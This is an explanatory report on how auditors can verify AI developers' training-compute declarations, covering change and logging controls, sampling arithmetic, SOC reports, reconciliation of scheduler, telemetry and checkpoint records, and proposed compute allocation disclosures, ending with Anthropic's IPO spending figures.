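A small change to the metering code can have a large effect on the total. Suppose an engineer tidies up a report by leaving out jobs that ended in an error. If a run is interrupted as often as Llama 3.1's was and the scheduler marks each interrupted job as failed, the report would omit almost the whole run, although most of the work in those jobs went into the model.

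To test how the developer manages such changes, the auditor starts with a list of what the developer deployed (put into live use). The list should come from the deployment system or from a comparison of successive versions of the live code. A change that nobody approved has no approval ticket, so a sample of tickets, though easy to draw, would miss it. The auditor can find it only by working backwards from the live system.

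For each change in the sample, the auditor looks for:

- a review by someone other than the author
- test results for the same version that went live
- an approval that came before deployment
- the identity of the person or program that deployed it.

AUASB treats writing a change and deploying it as separate rights, so that one person can't do both unnoticed. Emergency changes need a faster route, but GAO still expects the developer to document, analyse and review them. An auditor should also ask how many there were. If a third of all changes were emergencies, engineers were probably using the emergency route to avoid review.

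Besides the metering code, the same test should cover the table that gives each chip's peak speed, the list that matches project labels to models, and the scheduler settings that control which parts of the cluster keep records. Changes to these can also alter the figure, but developers may treat them as data or settings and let people edit them without review. For example, changing the peak speed for one type of chip from its 16-bit to its 8-bit value would double that chip's contribution to the total without any change to the code.

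Auditors should separately test any move from one scheduler to another. AUASB lists incomplete, duplicate and inaccurate data among the risks of converting to a new system, and gives balancing the old system against the new one as a control. For a cluster, that means comparing each project's number of jobs and total chip-hours before and after the move.

Approval is evidence that a second person accepted a change, but reviewers often accept mistakes. GAO's list of audit tools includes parallel simulation, in which the auditor runs the client's real data through a separate copy of the software, after analysing the code to make sure it works the same way. For compute, the auditor could run a month of scheduler records through the approved version of the metering code and compare the result with the developer's report for the same month. A difference would suggest that the live code was not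 the approved code, or that someone had edited the report. A mistake in the approved code would affect both results, so the auditor has to write an independent calculation to check the logic.

### Logging: was it on, and who could turn it off?

FISCAM's example controls follow the catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has separate controls for log content, logging failures, time stamps and log retention. An auditor can test each of these on a training cluster, and can also check who has permission to switch logging off.

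The auditor first checks the settings for each part of the cluster. These should show that the scheduler records the user, project, chips, start and end of every job, and that telemetry reaches the central database. The system should also log what administrators do, especially when they edit or delete the record of a finished job. Without that log, the auditor cannot tell whether the job records were changed. The auditor also compares the settings on individual machines with the approved settings, since a cluster of thousands of machines will usually have some that missed an update.

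Some administrators need to be able to turn logging off, for instance during repairs. The auditor lists these administrators, using the method from the access test, and checks whether turning logging off leaves a record somewhere they cannot edit. This record is needed because a log that stops looks much like the log of an idle machine.

An alert should therefore go off when a machine stops sending records. The auditor can ask the developer to disconnect one test machine and time the response. A single test is good evidence of whether the alert works, but poor evidence of how staff usually respond, because they know an auditor is in the building. To check their response during the rest of the year, the auditor picks real alerts and looks for the explanation that someone wrote at the time. Hundreds of alerts closed within seconds and without comment suggest that nobody was reading them.

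Small clock errors have little effect on the compute total for a long run. If a server's clock is five minutes slow when a 60-day run begins and correct when it ends, the error in the run's length is less than 0.01%. But the same five minutes could prevent an auditor from matching a short job in the scheduler with the power reading it caused, or make an edit that came before its approval seem to come after it. Confusing time zones can add or remove whole hours. To test synchronisation, the auditor compares the clocks on a sample of machines with a common time source and reads the alerts for clocks that drifted.

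Retention is often the weakest point, because detailed telemetry takes up a lot of space and operators rarely need it after a few weeks. A developer may delete second-by-second readings after 30 days and keep only hourly averages. If it declares a model's compute six months after training, the most independent evidence of utilisation will be gone. The auditor compares the retention period with the time between the first relevant job and the likely date of an audit, then asks for the oldest records that should still exist. The auditor can also restore an old backup to check that it is still readable.

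These tests can show that the logging system was on and protected, but an auditor needs other evidence to show that every job reached the log.

### How many items do auditors test?

Auditors usually test a sample of 45 for a control that operates often. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) gives the following sample sizes for controls that operate more than once a week, at 90% confidence and in populations of more than 5,000. A deviation is a case in which someone didn't follow the control, such as a change made without approval.

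| Items tested | Deviations allowed if the auditor will tolerate a rate of 5% | Deviations allowed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
| 158 | 4 | 10 |

The arithmetic behind the first row is simple. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, the chance of picking 45 at random and finding none of them would be

0.95^45 ≈ 9.9%.

An auditor who finds no deviations can be about 90% confident that the true deviation rate is below 5%. GAO uses this confidence level because auditors normally get more evidence about the same controls from other tests.

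Controls that operate less often need fewer tests. GAO suggests testing two items for a quarterly control, two to four for a monthly one and five to nine for a weekly one. For a control that operates once or twice a year, such as a full review of access rights, the auditor may need to test every instance. For an automatic check inside a program, one or a few examples can be enough if the controls over access and changes work, because the program applies the check to every job in the same way unless someone alters it.

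An auditor can draw one sample across several clusters only if the clusters have the same controls. If each cluster has its own administrators and process for approving changes, each needs a separate sample. An auditor could need to test 180 items at a developer with four chip families run by four separate teams, compared with 45 at a developer with uniform controls.

If the developer can't find the evidence for an item and the auditor has no other way to test it, GAO counts the item as a deviation. An auditor who finds too many deviations can't add more items and use the table again, because the table's probabilities hold only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Otherwise, an auditor could keep sampling until the result looked acceptable.

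This kind of sampling is good at finding careless habits but is likely to miss a single harmful act. Suppose a developer makes 6,000 changes a year to the systems that meter its compute. At a tolerable rate of 5%, 300 of those changes could lack approval, and one of them could remove an entire training run from the declared figure. If only one change is harmful, a sample of 45 has a 0.75% chance of including it.

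Auditors of software don't have to rely on samples, because developers commonly keep code changes, reviews and test results in electronic form. A script can check all 6,000 changes for approval by a second person. GAO notes that automated tools make it possible to test every item in a population. The auditor can then read the few dozen changes that affect which jobs are counted, even if their paperwork is in order. For a compute figure, this is much better than a random sample, and it may not take longer.

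### From an exception to a deficiency

If the auditor samples 45 changes and finds one that lacks approval, the table allows it at the 10% rate but not at the 5% rate. If the auditor had expected the risk from this control to be low, GAO allows them to revise it to moderate. If two changes lack approval, the auditor should conclude that the control didn't work and treat the risk as high.

The number is only part of the assessment, because the auditor also has to find the cause. If an engineer fixed a crash overnight and forgot to ask for a review the next day, the control failed in operation. If the developer has no procedure for reviewing emergency changes afterwards, the control is badly designed, and every emergency change in the year is open to doubt. If the developer wrote a rule but never put it into effect, the failure is one of implementation.

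GAO considers a control deficient if it doesn't allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent an error or to find and correct it in time. The auditor tells management about the deficiency and asks whether another control might compensate for it. If management names one, the auditor has to test that control too. AUASB gives a simple alternative for changes, which is to read the full change log and check whether any unauthorised change affected the control in question. This works only if the people who made the changes couldn't edit the log.

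Whether a control can compensate also depends on how small an error it would catch. Suppose the finance department compares metered chip-hours with the cloud provider's bills and investigates any difference above 5%. On the fleet of 50,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.6% of a year's chip-hours, so a yearly comparison would miss it. A monthly comparison would catch the run if it all fell within one month, when it would be about 19% of the total, but not if it were spread evenly over the year.

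In financial auditing, the most serious control deficiency is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent a material error in its accounts or detect it in time. In a compute declaration, unapproved changes that could hide a tenth of the chip-hours would be most serious if the declared total was just below a legal threshold.

If a control is deficient, the figure may still be right, but the auditor has to get more evidence directly, for example by recalculating the total, or give less assurance.

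### What SOC reports cover

Many developers rent some of their chips, so part of the evidence is in another company's systems. A cloud provider can't let every customer's auditor test its controls, so it hires one auditor and gives customers the report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports, which are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

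A SOC 1 report covers controls likely to matter for customers' financial accounts. A SOC 2 report must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The category closest to compute metering is processing integrity, which is optional and concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

Both come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. GAO requires the report to be Type 2 if an auditor wants to use it as evidence that controls operated effectively.

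Even a clean Type 2 report leaves several things to check. The period it covers may end in September, while the training run continued until December. It may exclude a subcontractor, such as the company that operates the data centre. Its conclusions usually also depend on customers having certain controls of their own. If the provider expects the developer to manage its own user accounts, the report gives no assurance about which of the developer's engineers can delete job records.

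In *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, advises auditors of AI developers to obtain SOC 2 Type II or similar reports and confirm that these cover the training environments. This check is sensible because a developer might commission a SOC 2 report to reassure business customers. Such a report can thoroughly cover the systems that handle customers' data but leave out the research cluster.

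Even when a report includes the cluster, auditors may not have tested the compute figure. A security auditor would check whether outsiders can steal a model's weights and whether former employees can log in. If the metering code counted every eight-chip server as one chip, all the security controls would still pass. A SOC 1 report may be more useful for rented chips if it covers billing, since providers meter how long customers rented the chips to calculate their invoices. But a bill for chip-hours doesn't show which model the customer trained.

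Another check from the Cloud Security Alliance is closer to what a compute auditor needs. The auditor obtains an inventory of all the models that the developer built or modified during the period and compares it with the training job logs to see whether the inventory omits any. The check is meant for selecting models for a security review, but a large job that matches no model in the inventory would matter just as much to someone checking a claim that no model exceeds a threshold. The comparison relies on the job logs being complete, which depends on the controls over the scheduler.

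A developer's ordinary financial audit may already test some of these controls. AUASB limits the auditor's responsibility to controls with a direct link to the financial report. The total FLOP for a model has no such link, but how a company divides computing costs between serving customers and research can affect its reported profit margin. If the developer uses scheduler records to divide those costs, its auditors may have tested the controls over those records, though only as precisely as the accounts require.

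### Do weak controls go with wrong figures?

Some evidence from financial reporting links weak IT controls to less accurate forecasts by managers. Li, Peters, Richardson and Watson, in a 2012 article in *MIS Quarterly*, compared US companies that had disclosed material weaknesses in their IT controls with companies that had not. The link was stronger for weaknesses in the integrity of data processing than for weaknesses in access or in the structure of the system.

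The result supports testing controls and suggests that auditors should examine the metering code at least as closely as the list of administrators. It doesn't provide an error rate for compute figures. A forecast can be wrong because the business changed, even if every record was right, and companies with poor IT controls may also have inexperienced managers or unusually fast growth. Training compute is a count of past events, so good records should matter more for it than for a forecast, but nobody seems to have measured this.

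CoreWeave, which rents clusters of AI chips to developers, shows that a company can have weak controls and still produce acceptable accounts. In its *2025 Annual Report*, management disclosed that the company still had material weaknesses at the end of that year. These included weak IT general controls over the applications that support financial reporting, too little separation of duties, and too few qualified staff in accounting, finance and operations. The company attributed them to its rapid growth and to its years as a private company, when it did not need a public company's systems. It also stated that the deficiencies had not led to a material misstatement.

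A financial auditor who can't rely on a company's controls can still test more of its transactions directly by comparing invoices with contracts and payments. A compute auditor has fewer documents of this kind, because nobody sends an invoice when a developer's team uses the developer's own chips.

CoreWeave's remedies included new controls over access and program changes, which the tests above also cover. The company said it could not declare the weaknesses fixed until the new controls had worked long enough to test, and it was still working on the weaknesses in May 2026. The weaknesses concern financial applications, and the report doesn't link them to the scheduler or to the metering of customers' chip-hours. Still, a developer's auditor who wanted to use CoreWeave's bills as outside evidence would have to ask which systems produce them.

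The annual report contains neither management's assessment of internal control over financial reporting nor an auditor's opinion on it, because US rules give newly listed companies a transition period. An AI developer that has just gone public can use the same transition period, so its first annual report may offer little evidence about its IT controls.

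## How does an auditor check that the logs are complete and accurate?

A log is complete if it includes every job that belongs in it, and accurate if its details about each job are right. Good controls over access and changes make it less likely that someone altered a log, but preventing alterations doesn't help if a job was never logged. Auditors therefore also test the records themselves.

### The audit rule on a company's own records

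The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use a report produced by the company to test either the report's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over both. They must also judge whether the report is detailed enough. In a compute audit, for example, a correct monthly total of chip-hours for the whole company would be too broad to check how much compute one model used.

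The international rule is similar. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the version published in Britain by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), warns that a test of listed items is less reliable if the list is incomplete. The international standard-setter, the IAASB, is consulting until 15 December 2026 on *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which would strengthen the requirements on relevance and reliability.

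These standards concern financial statements, but a compute auditor could apply the rule almost unchanged. It would cover the scheduler's records and the lists that auditors use to test controls. The South African Institute of Chartered Accountants, SAICA (2017), includes lists of administrators, departed employees and system changes among its examples of company-produced information. If the list of changes is incomplete, a sample of 45 changes from it is weaker evidence about all changes than the sample size implies, because the missing changes could not have been selected.

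Auditors who extract the data themselves still have to test it, according to GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability*. Logging in to the scheduler's database directly protects them against edits to an exported file, but the database itself may be missing records.

A newer US rule covers electronic documents that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor. It applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). If a developer forwards a cloud provider's bill as a spreadsheet, the auditor must find out how the developer received and stored it, then test either whether anyone modified it or the controls that should have prevented this.

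### From the declared figure back to the chip

*IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, by the accounting firm BDO, describes how errors enter a figure as a company generates, processes, stores and presents data. An auditor can trace a declared figure, such as 30 million chip-hours of pretraining, back through the same steps.

The figure probably comes from a spreadsheet, where someone may have filtered out rows, typed over a cell or confused two units. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) seems to confuse units. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, analysed the records of a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs on which the developer Upstage trained a language model. The paper reports that failed automatic restarts took up about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. But training took 1,294 hours on 480 GPUs, so 2.7% of it is 35 hours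 of the whole job, or about 16,800 GPU-hours. An auditor can find such a mistake by recalculating the figure from the inputs.

The spreadsheet comes from a database query that selects jobs by project label and date. If the query selects only jobs that started in July, it leaves out July's share of a job that started on 30 June. If it combines two tables incorrectly, it can count the same job twice. To catch such errors, the auditor reads the query, runs it again and calculates the chip-hours of a few jobs by hand.

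The database may have gaps, for instance because a transfer failed halfway. Telemetry arrives at regular intervals, so the auditor can check for gaps by counting the readings. A machine that sends a reading every 30 seconds should have 2,880 readings a day for each measurement.

Telemetry comes from a collector, a small program on each machine that takes readings from the chips and sends them to the database. Readings may be missing because the collector crashed or because engineers forgot to install it on a new machine. The scheduler writes its own job records, which can also contain errors, such as a wrong end time for a job if the scheduler loses contact with a machine.

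A reading taken at the chip can be correct but measure something other than what the auditor needs. Lablup recorded GPU utilisation above 99% during stable training, but this figure is the share of time the chips were busy, not the share of their peak speed they achieved.

The auditor can test the whole chain at once by running a job on eight chips for exactly one hour and checking that eight chip-hours appear in the final report. This is a good test of ordinary jobs, but it provides no evidence about jobs run outside the scheduler.

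### Sampling from the log and sampling from the chips

To test accuracy, an auditor starts from entries in the log and looks for other evidence of each job. Telemetry should show activity on the listed chips between the start and end times, and the first and last steps in the training software's log should fall within that period. A few large jobs usually account for most of the chip-hours, so the auditor can check every job above a certain size. The FRC cautions that the results of such a selection can't be projected to the items left out, so the auditor also needs to test a random sample of the smaller jobs.

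No test that starts from the log can find a job that is missing from it. An older version of the PCAOB's sampling standard gives the example of an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts it has recorded for them. These confirmations can't reveal unrecorded debts, even if the auditor checks every recorded one. The FRC suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements to find out whether a company has understated what it owes its suppliers. An auditor should check a compute declaration in the same way, using records other than the log, because the developer usually gains from a low figure.

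SAICA advises auditors to identify what the company should have recorded and to sample from that. For compute, this is the activity of every installed chip in every hour of the period. The auditor picks a chip and an hour at random and looks for a job in the scheduler's records. If there is none, telemetry should show that the chip was idle. A chip that was working without a recorded job is an exception. A chip with no telemetry for that hour is also an exception, because nobody can tell what it was doing.

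Suppose that 2% of all chip-hours were used for work missing from the log. Each draw then has a 98% chance of landing elsewhere, and the chance that 60 draws hit at least one missing chip-hour is

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%.

To reach 95%, the auditor needs 149 draws. Any number of draws from the log itself would find none.

The number of draws depends on how large the missing work is compared with the fleet. The table uses the earlier assumption of H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

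| Missing work | Share of a year's chip-hours | Chance that 60 draws hit it | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP on a fleet of 50,000 chips | 16% | Over 99.9% | 18 |
| The 2% example | 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 10^25 FLOP on a fleet of 50,000 chips | 1.6% | 62% | 186 |
| 10^25 FLOP on a fleet of 500,000 chips | 0.16% | 9% | 1,871 |

The sampling arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognises a missing chip-hour when it appears in the sample. If telemetry wrongly shows the chip as idle, the auditor will accept the blank entry. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls this kind of failure nonsampling risk, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

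The auditor also has to sample chips and hours independently. Reading the whole year's history of 60 random machines would certainly find a secret run that used the entire cluster for a week, but would have only a 70% chance of finding one that used 2% of the machines all year. Checking every machine in 60 random hours would certainly find the second run but could miss the first, so an auditor who can do both checks should.

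When both records are electronic, sampling may be unnecessary. *AS 1105* lists automated procedures as one case where an auditor might test every item. A script could compare the scheduler's records with telemetry for all 440 million chip-hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year. Sampling is still useful for checks that people have to do in person, such as reading the serial numbers in a rack.

Both approaches depend on a full list of chips, which shouldn't come from the scheduler. At the cluster that Lablup studied, nobody renewed the GPUs' software licences after technicians replaced some hardware, so for hours the scheduler couldn't assign some of the installed machines. A developer could also have machines that it never registered with the scheduler. The auditor can build the list from purchase records and a physical count, then check it against records held by others.

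### Reconciling four records of one run

For an individual run, the auditor can compare the records of several internal systems and look for an explanation of every difference, a process called reconciliation.

- The scheduler records how many chips the run reserved, and for how long.
- Telemetry shows whether those chips were working.
- Checkpoints and training curves show how far the training got. A training curve plots the model's error against the number of steps.
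- Internal cost allocation shows how many chip-hours the finance department charged to the project.

Agreement between different kinds of evidence normally gives more assurance than any one of them alone, but only if they have different origins. Finance departments may take chip-hours from the scheduler, and then a match shows only that they copied the number correctly. A mismatch is more informative, for example if finance charged a project for a cluster that is missing from the scheduler's records. Training curves are a better check on the scheduler because separate software writes them and they measure progress through the data instead of time.

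Lablup's figures are detailed enough to try part of this. Its telemetry covers 55 days, or 1,320 hours, in which 504 GPUs could provide about 665,000 chip-hours. The software that tracked the training recorded 24 runs totaling 1,294 hours. If all the runs fall within the 55 days, they used about 621,000 chip-hours on 480 GPUs, or 93% of what was available. Three spare machines account for another 5%, and the gaps between runs for 2%. An auditor would still need telemetry to confirm that the spare machines were not training something else.

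Storage records provide a separate estimate of the training time. Lablup counted 523 checkpoint saves from sudden peaks in the data written to storage. The median interval between saves was 133.5 minutes in the main phase of training, and 199 and 81.5 minutes in two later phases. Multiplying the number of saves in each phase by that phase's median interval gives about 1,185 hours. Adding the time lost between the last checkpoint and each failure, and the time spent loading data at the start of each run, brings the total to about 1,220 hours, which is 6% below the tracking software's total. The difference may come from using medians, or from saves that Lablup's method missed. An auditor who had the time of every save could find out which.

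Chip activity also dipped briefly whenever storage peaked, because saving a checkpoint interrupts training. An auditor can therefore match telemetry, storage and the training log at hundreds of points in one run. Faking a consistent pattern across all three would take a lot of work.

Counting the surviving checkpoint files would be less reliable. Each save wrote about 1.3 terabytes, so 523 saves would have added about 680 terabytes. The space in use grew by only about 510 terabytes, which suggests someone deleted or overwrote some files.

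The auditor should reconcile chip-hours rather than the number of entries in each record, because these counts can differ even when the records are correct. The scheduler lists 224 training sessions over 73 days, many of which never reached training, while the tracking software shows 24 runs. Lablup's failure records show 17 hardware events, 21 failures of individual machines or 23 runs that ended abnormally, depending on the system and the unit of counting. The auditor should use the counts only to find out where a difference in chip-hours comes from.

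### Innocent causes of difference

Even honest records of a large run rarely match exactly.

| Cause | Effect on the records | How the auditor can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a failure | The chips repeat work, so chip-hours exceed what the final number of steps implies | Step numbers in the training log jump back to the last checkpoint |
| Hot spares (machines kept ready to replace a failed one) | Chips are switched on or reserved but do no training | Low activity and power, then a failure elsewhere when the spare starts work |
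| Shared machines | Two jobs can each appear to use all the chips in one machine | Records for individual chips |
| Clock drift | A job seems to start after its own first power reading | The same time difference appears in other jobs on that machine |
| Expired data | One record ends earlier than the others | The written retention period matches the date of the gap |

On the cluster in Lablup's study, training lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress each time it ended abnormally, for a total of 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the training time. Loading after a restart took a median of another 31 minutes. When the operators first scaled training up to 60 machines, loading took more than eight hours, during which 480 reserved GPUs did almost no training. Tests on two to four machines had not revealed the problem. The five organisations that ran the cluster found the cause, a storage bottleneck, only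 by putting their separate records on a single timeline.

Operators there also assigned small jobs to suspect machines to keep them out of the main training run. On one eight-GPU machine, these jobs overlapped with 793 hours of training that excluded the machine, or about 6,300 chip-hours. An auditor could not tell from the scheduler's records alone whether the jobs did useful work or just kept the machine occupied.

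A difference can also arise when the chips really did more arithmetic than the developer declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which recomputation raised the total the chips performed to 1.5 × 10^25. The auditor can check the training settings for recomputation and estimate how much arithmetic it should have added.

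Interruptions become much more frequent as clusters grow. *Mycroft* (2025), a study of a tool for tracing faults in training, cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. It also describes jobs that get stuck without an alert and leave chips idle until someone notices. The scheduler would normally keep counting those chips as in use.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or about nine a day in total if each server had eight GPUs. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on effective training. With 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes and recovery times of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta's new method raises that share to 80% by restarting only the group of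 GPUs with the fault while the others continue.

An auditor has to know which hours a utilisation figure covers. If a developer measures utilisation while training is going smoothly and applies it to every reserved chip-hour, the compute estimate will be too high. The overstatement is 3–5% if training makes progress during 95–97% of those hours, but at 44% the estimate is 2.3 times the true figure.

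The new method also affects the token count. While a group of chips recovers, it contributes nothing to the weight updates, so the amount of data the model learns from varies between steps. Multiplying the number of steps by the full amount of data per step would overstate the token count, so the auditor needs the actual count for each step.

A developer could also use a long interruption to hide a run by logging the run's hours as recovery time. Telemetry can help detect this, since chips waiting for a restart should use much less power than chips training another model.

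Explaining each interruption separately would take too long. At one failure every 18 minutes, a 60-day run would have 4,800 failures. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 reports of failed training jobs at a large cloud company, found that 89.9% required detailed manual analysis of the logs. An auditor could instead sort the interruptions by cause, examine a sample of each kind and add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained.

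The unexplained chip-hours then have to be too few to change the conclusion. For the fleet of 50,000 H100s, a gap of less than 1.6% of the year's chip-hours is too small to contain a whole run of 10^25 FLOP, but it could still contain the last tenth of a run that the developer declared as just under the threshold.

### How long do detailed records last?

For the training that Lablup studied, session logs cover 73 days but detailed telemetry covers only 55. An auditor would have no telemetry to compare with the scheduler's records for at least 18 days, about a quarter of the period. Within the 55 days, the telemetry has readings only every 30 seconds. Most checkpoint saves were shorter than that, so Lablup had to estimate their length. The 30-second gaps hardly matter for a total over several weeks. The monitoring also didn't measure the speed of individual training steps, which is a more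 serious problem for a compute auditor because any utilisation figure based on step times would have to come from the training software.

Storage costs are a weak reason for deleting telemetry early. The 55 days of readings took up about 126 gigabytes before compression. At the same rate per GPU, a year of readings from 50,000 GPUs would need about 83 terabytes, as much as 64 of the checkpoints in this training campaign.

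Some of the most detailed data may never reach permanent storage. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that collects data from each GPU every 5–20 seconds to diagnose faults. The data stay in the servers' memory only temporarily.

If a company's retention policy would destroy evidence, the FRC tells auditors to ask the company to keep the data or to do the test while the data still exist. For a training run, this means agreeing on retention before the run starts or appointing the auditor while it is under way. An auditor who arrives after the telemetry has been deleted can still compare the scheduler's records with training curves and any remaining checkpoints. But if a chip has no recorded job, there may be no internal evidence left to show whether it was idle or doing unlogged work.

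## Can logs show what the compute was used for?

An auditor can account for every chip-hour in a year and still be wrong about what the chips were doing. The scheduler measures how long a job ran and on which chips, but it takes the job's purpose from a label that an engineer typed or a script filled in. If an engineer submits a training job under a project called "customer support", the hours and the yearly total will be correct and telemetry will show that the chips were busy, but the label will be wrong. A declaration that divides compute between training, research and customers depends on these labels, and so does a declared total for training.

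### Where training and inference overlap

Pretraining is fairly easy to recognise, because thousands of chips exchange weight updates after every step. Chips that answer customers' requests usually work in much smaller groups. Other kinds of work are harder to identify.

Chips perform the same operation when they generate attempts for reinforcement learning, produce synthetic training data or answer a customer. A developer may also be running many copies of its own model to write code for its researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) groups reinforcement learning attempts, evaluations and internal coding agents as "internal inference", then divides that category by whether the work helps to make models more capable. A developer that reported only "training" and "inference" could defensibly put much of its reinforcement learning under either heading.

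A label can also become wrong after the job has finished. For example, a developer might correctly log a customer's conversation in March as inference. If the developer trains a model on that conversation in June, the compute used for the conversation has contributed to the model, but it is still labeled as inference in the March log.

Compute logged as customer use can even support the developer's own research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that publicly sold models could do AI research whose results return to the developer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside company that generates synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts and sends back the filtered results. If that company were a paying customer, the developer's log would correctly record a sale.

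### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. The group wants developers to slow down their research, and these "verified compute allocation disclosures" would let a developer prove that it had done so. According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the visible compute is divided as claimed and that the developer has no hidden compute. Checking for hidden compute mostly means looking for undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen describe a procedure for checking the visible compute.

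The developer first enters every workload in one database, with its chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the type of work.

| Field | Research and development | Customers' requests | Internal inference | Monitoring for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | API key or login | API key | Owner |
| Model | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
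| Transcript | Not required | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Whether it feeds into training | Not required | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Links to other work | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it | None | AI research jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the person or program sending requests to a model. The exceptions for transcripts cover zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's answers.

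The links are the most useful addition to an ordinary scheduler's records. AI agents can now start experiments themselves, so the "user" of a job may be a program. The links let an auditor trace a coding agent's session, which looks like inference, to the training jobs the agent launched. The missing model field for research jobs doesn't matter for dividing compute by purpose, but an auditor checking one model's training total would have to work out from the code and datasets which model each job belonged to.

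Next, the developer converts the hours of all its chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can considerably change the share of compute that each use appears to take. Suppose 10,000 H100s serve customers while 10,000 newer chips do research. Research takes 67% of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75% if it counts as three. Either ratio might be defensible, since a newer chip can be twice as fast as an H100 at training and three times as fast at generating text. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their ratios.

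The developer then sorts the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, using both an AI classifier and people. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, including experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The developer also estimates idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

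Every two weeks or so, the developer publishes the division, its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If one mislabelled project takes a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category, 30 independent draws have a 96% chance of including it. If it takes a hundredth, the chance is 26% for one report and over 99% for a year of fortnightly reports. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the description.

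Dean and Larsen want these reports to appear where a false report would have consequences. They would start by including them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move them to financial reports or put them under a law with stronger penalties. A third-party auditor would verify each report.

Their example of a finished report uses illustrative figures, not a company's data. It gives 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 7% to idle chips, and 4% each to other research and to classifiers that check for misuse. The remaining 2% is inference run for customers that the developer later trains on. The summary figure for capabilities includes this 2%, for a total of 66%, even though customers requested that work.

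### How much cheating could the audit miss?

Dean and Larsen don't consider this baseline robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that developers will use outside compute or label capabilities research as something else. Developers could do either without explicitly lying. If only capabilities research is limited, managers will tend to put borderline projects in another category. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report state that the company is doing neither. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them, but a chief executive who has to make such a statement will probably order internal checks first.

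Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody can check this estimate against experience, because no developer appears to have published a disclosure of this kind. Larsen and Dean (2026) write on the project's blog that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

An error of 6% would hardly affect a claim that most compute goes to research. It matters much more under a cap, such as the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean discuss. If the error is 6% of all compute, a developer could use 21% without detection, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The error is larger still relative to a legal threshold. On the fleet of 50,000 H100s from the earlier examples, 6% of a year's chip-hours is enough for almost four training runs of 10^25 FLOP. An audit precise enough to verify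 a broad division of compute could therefore miss the whole training run of a model that the EU regulates.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can already see roughly how Anthropic divides its spending on compute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, reports this spending by accounting category. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines these figures with its own estimates.

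| Spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue, mainly serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

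The $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, is what remains after subtracting the cost of revenue and the estimate for free access, not a figure Anthropic declared. It is close to Dean and Larsen's 64%, but it measures money, and it includes safety research and ordinary internal use of Claude. The comparison also depends on free users, who would count as customers in Dean and Larsen's categories. Adding the estimate for their access to the cost of revenue raises the share for serving customers from about 27% to 34%.

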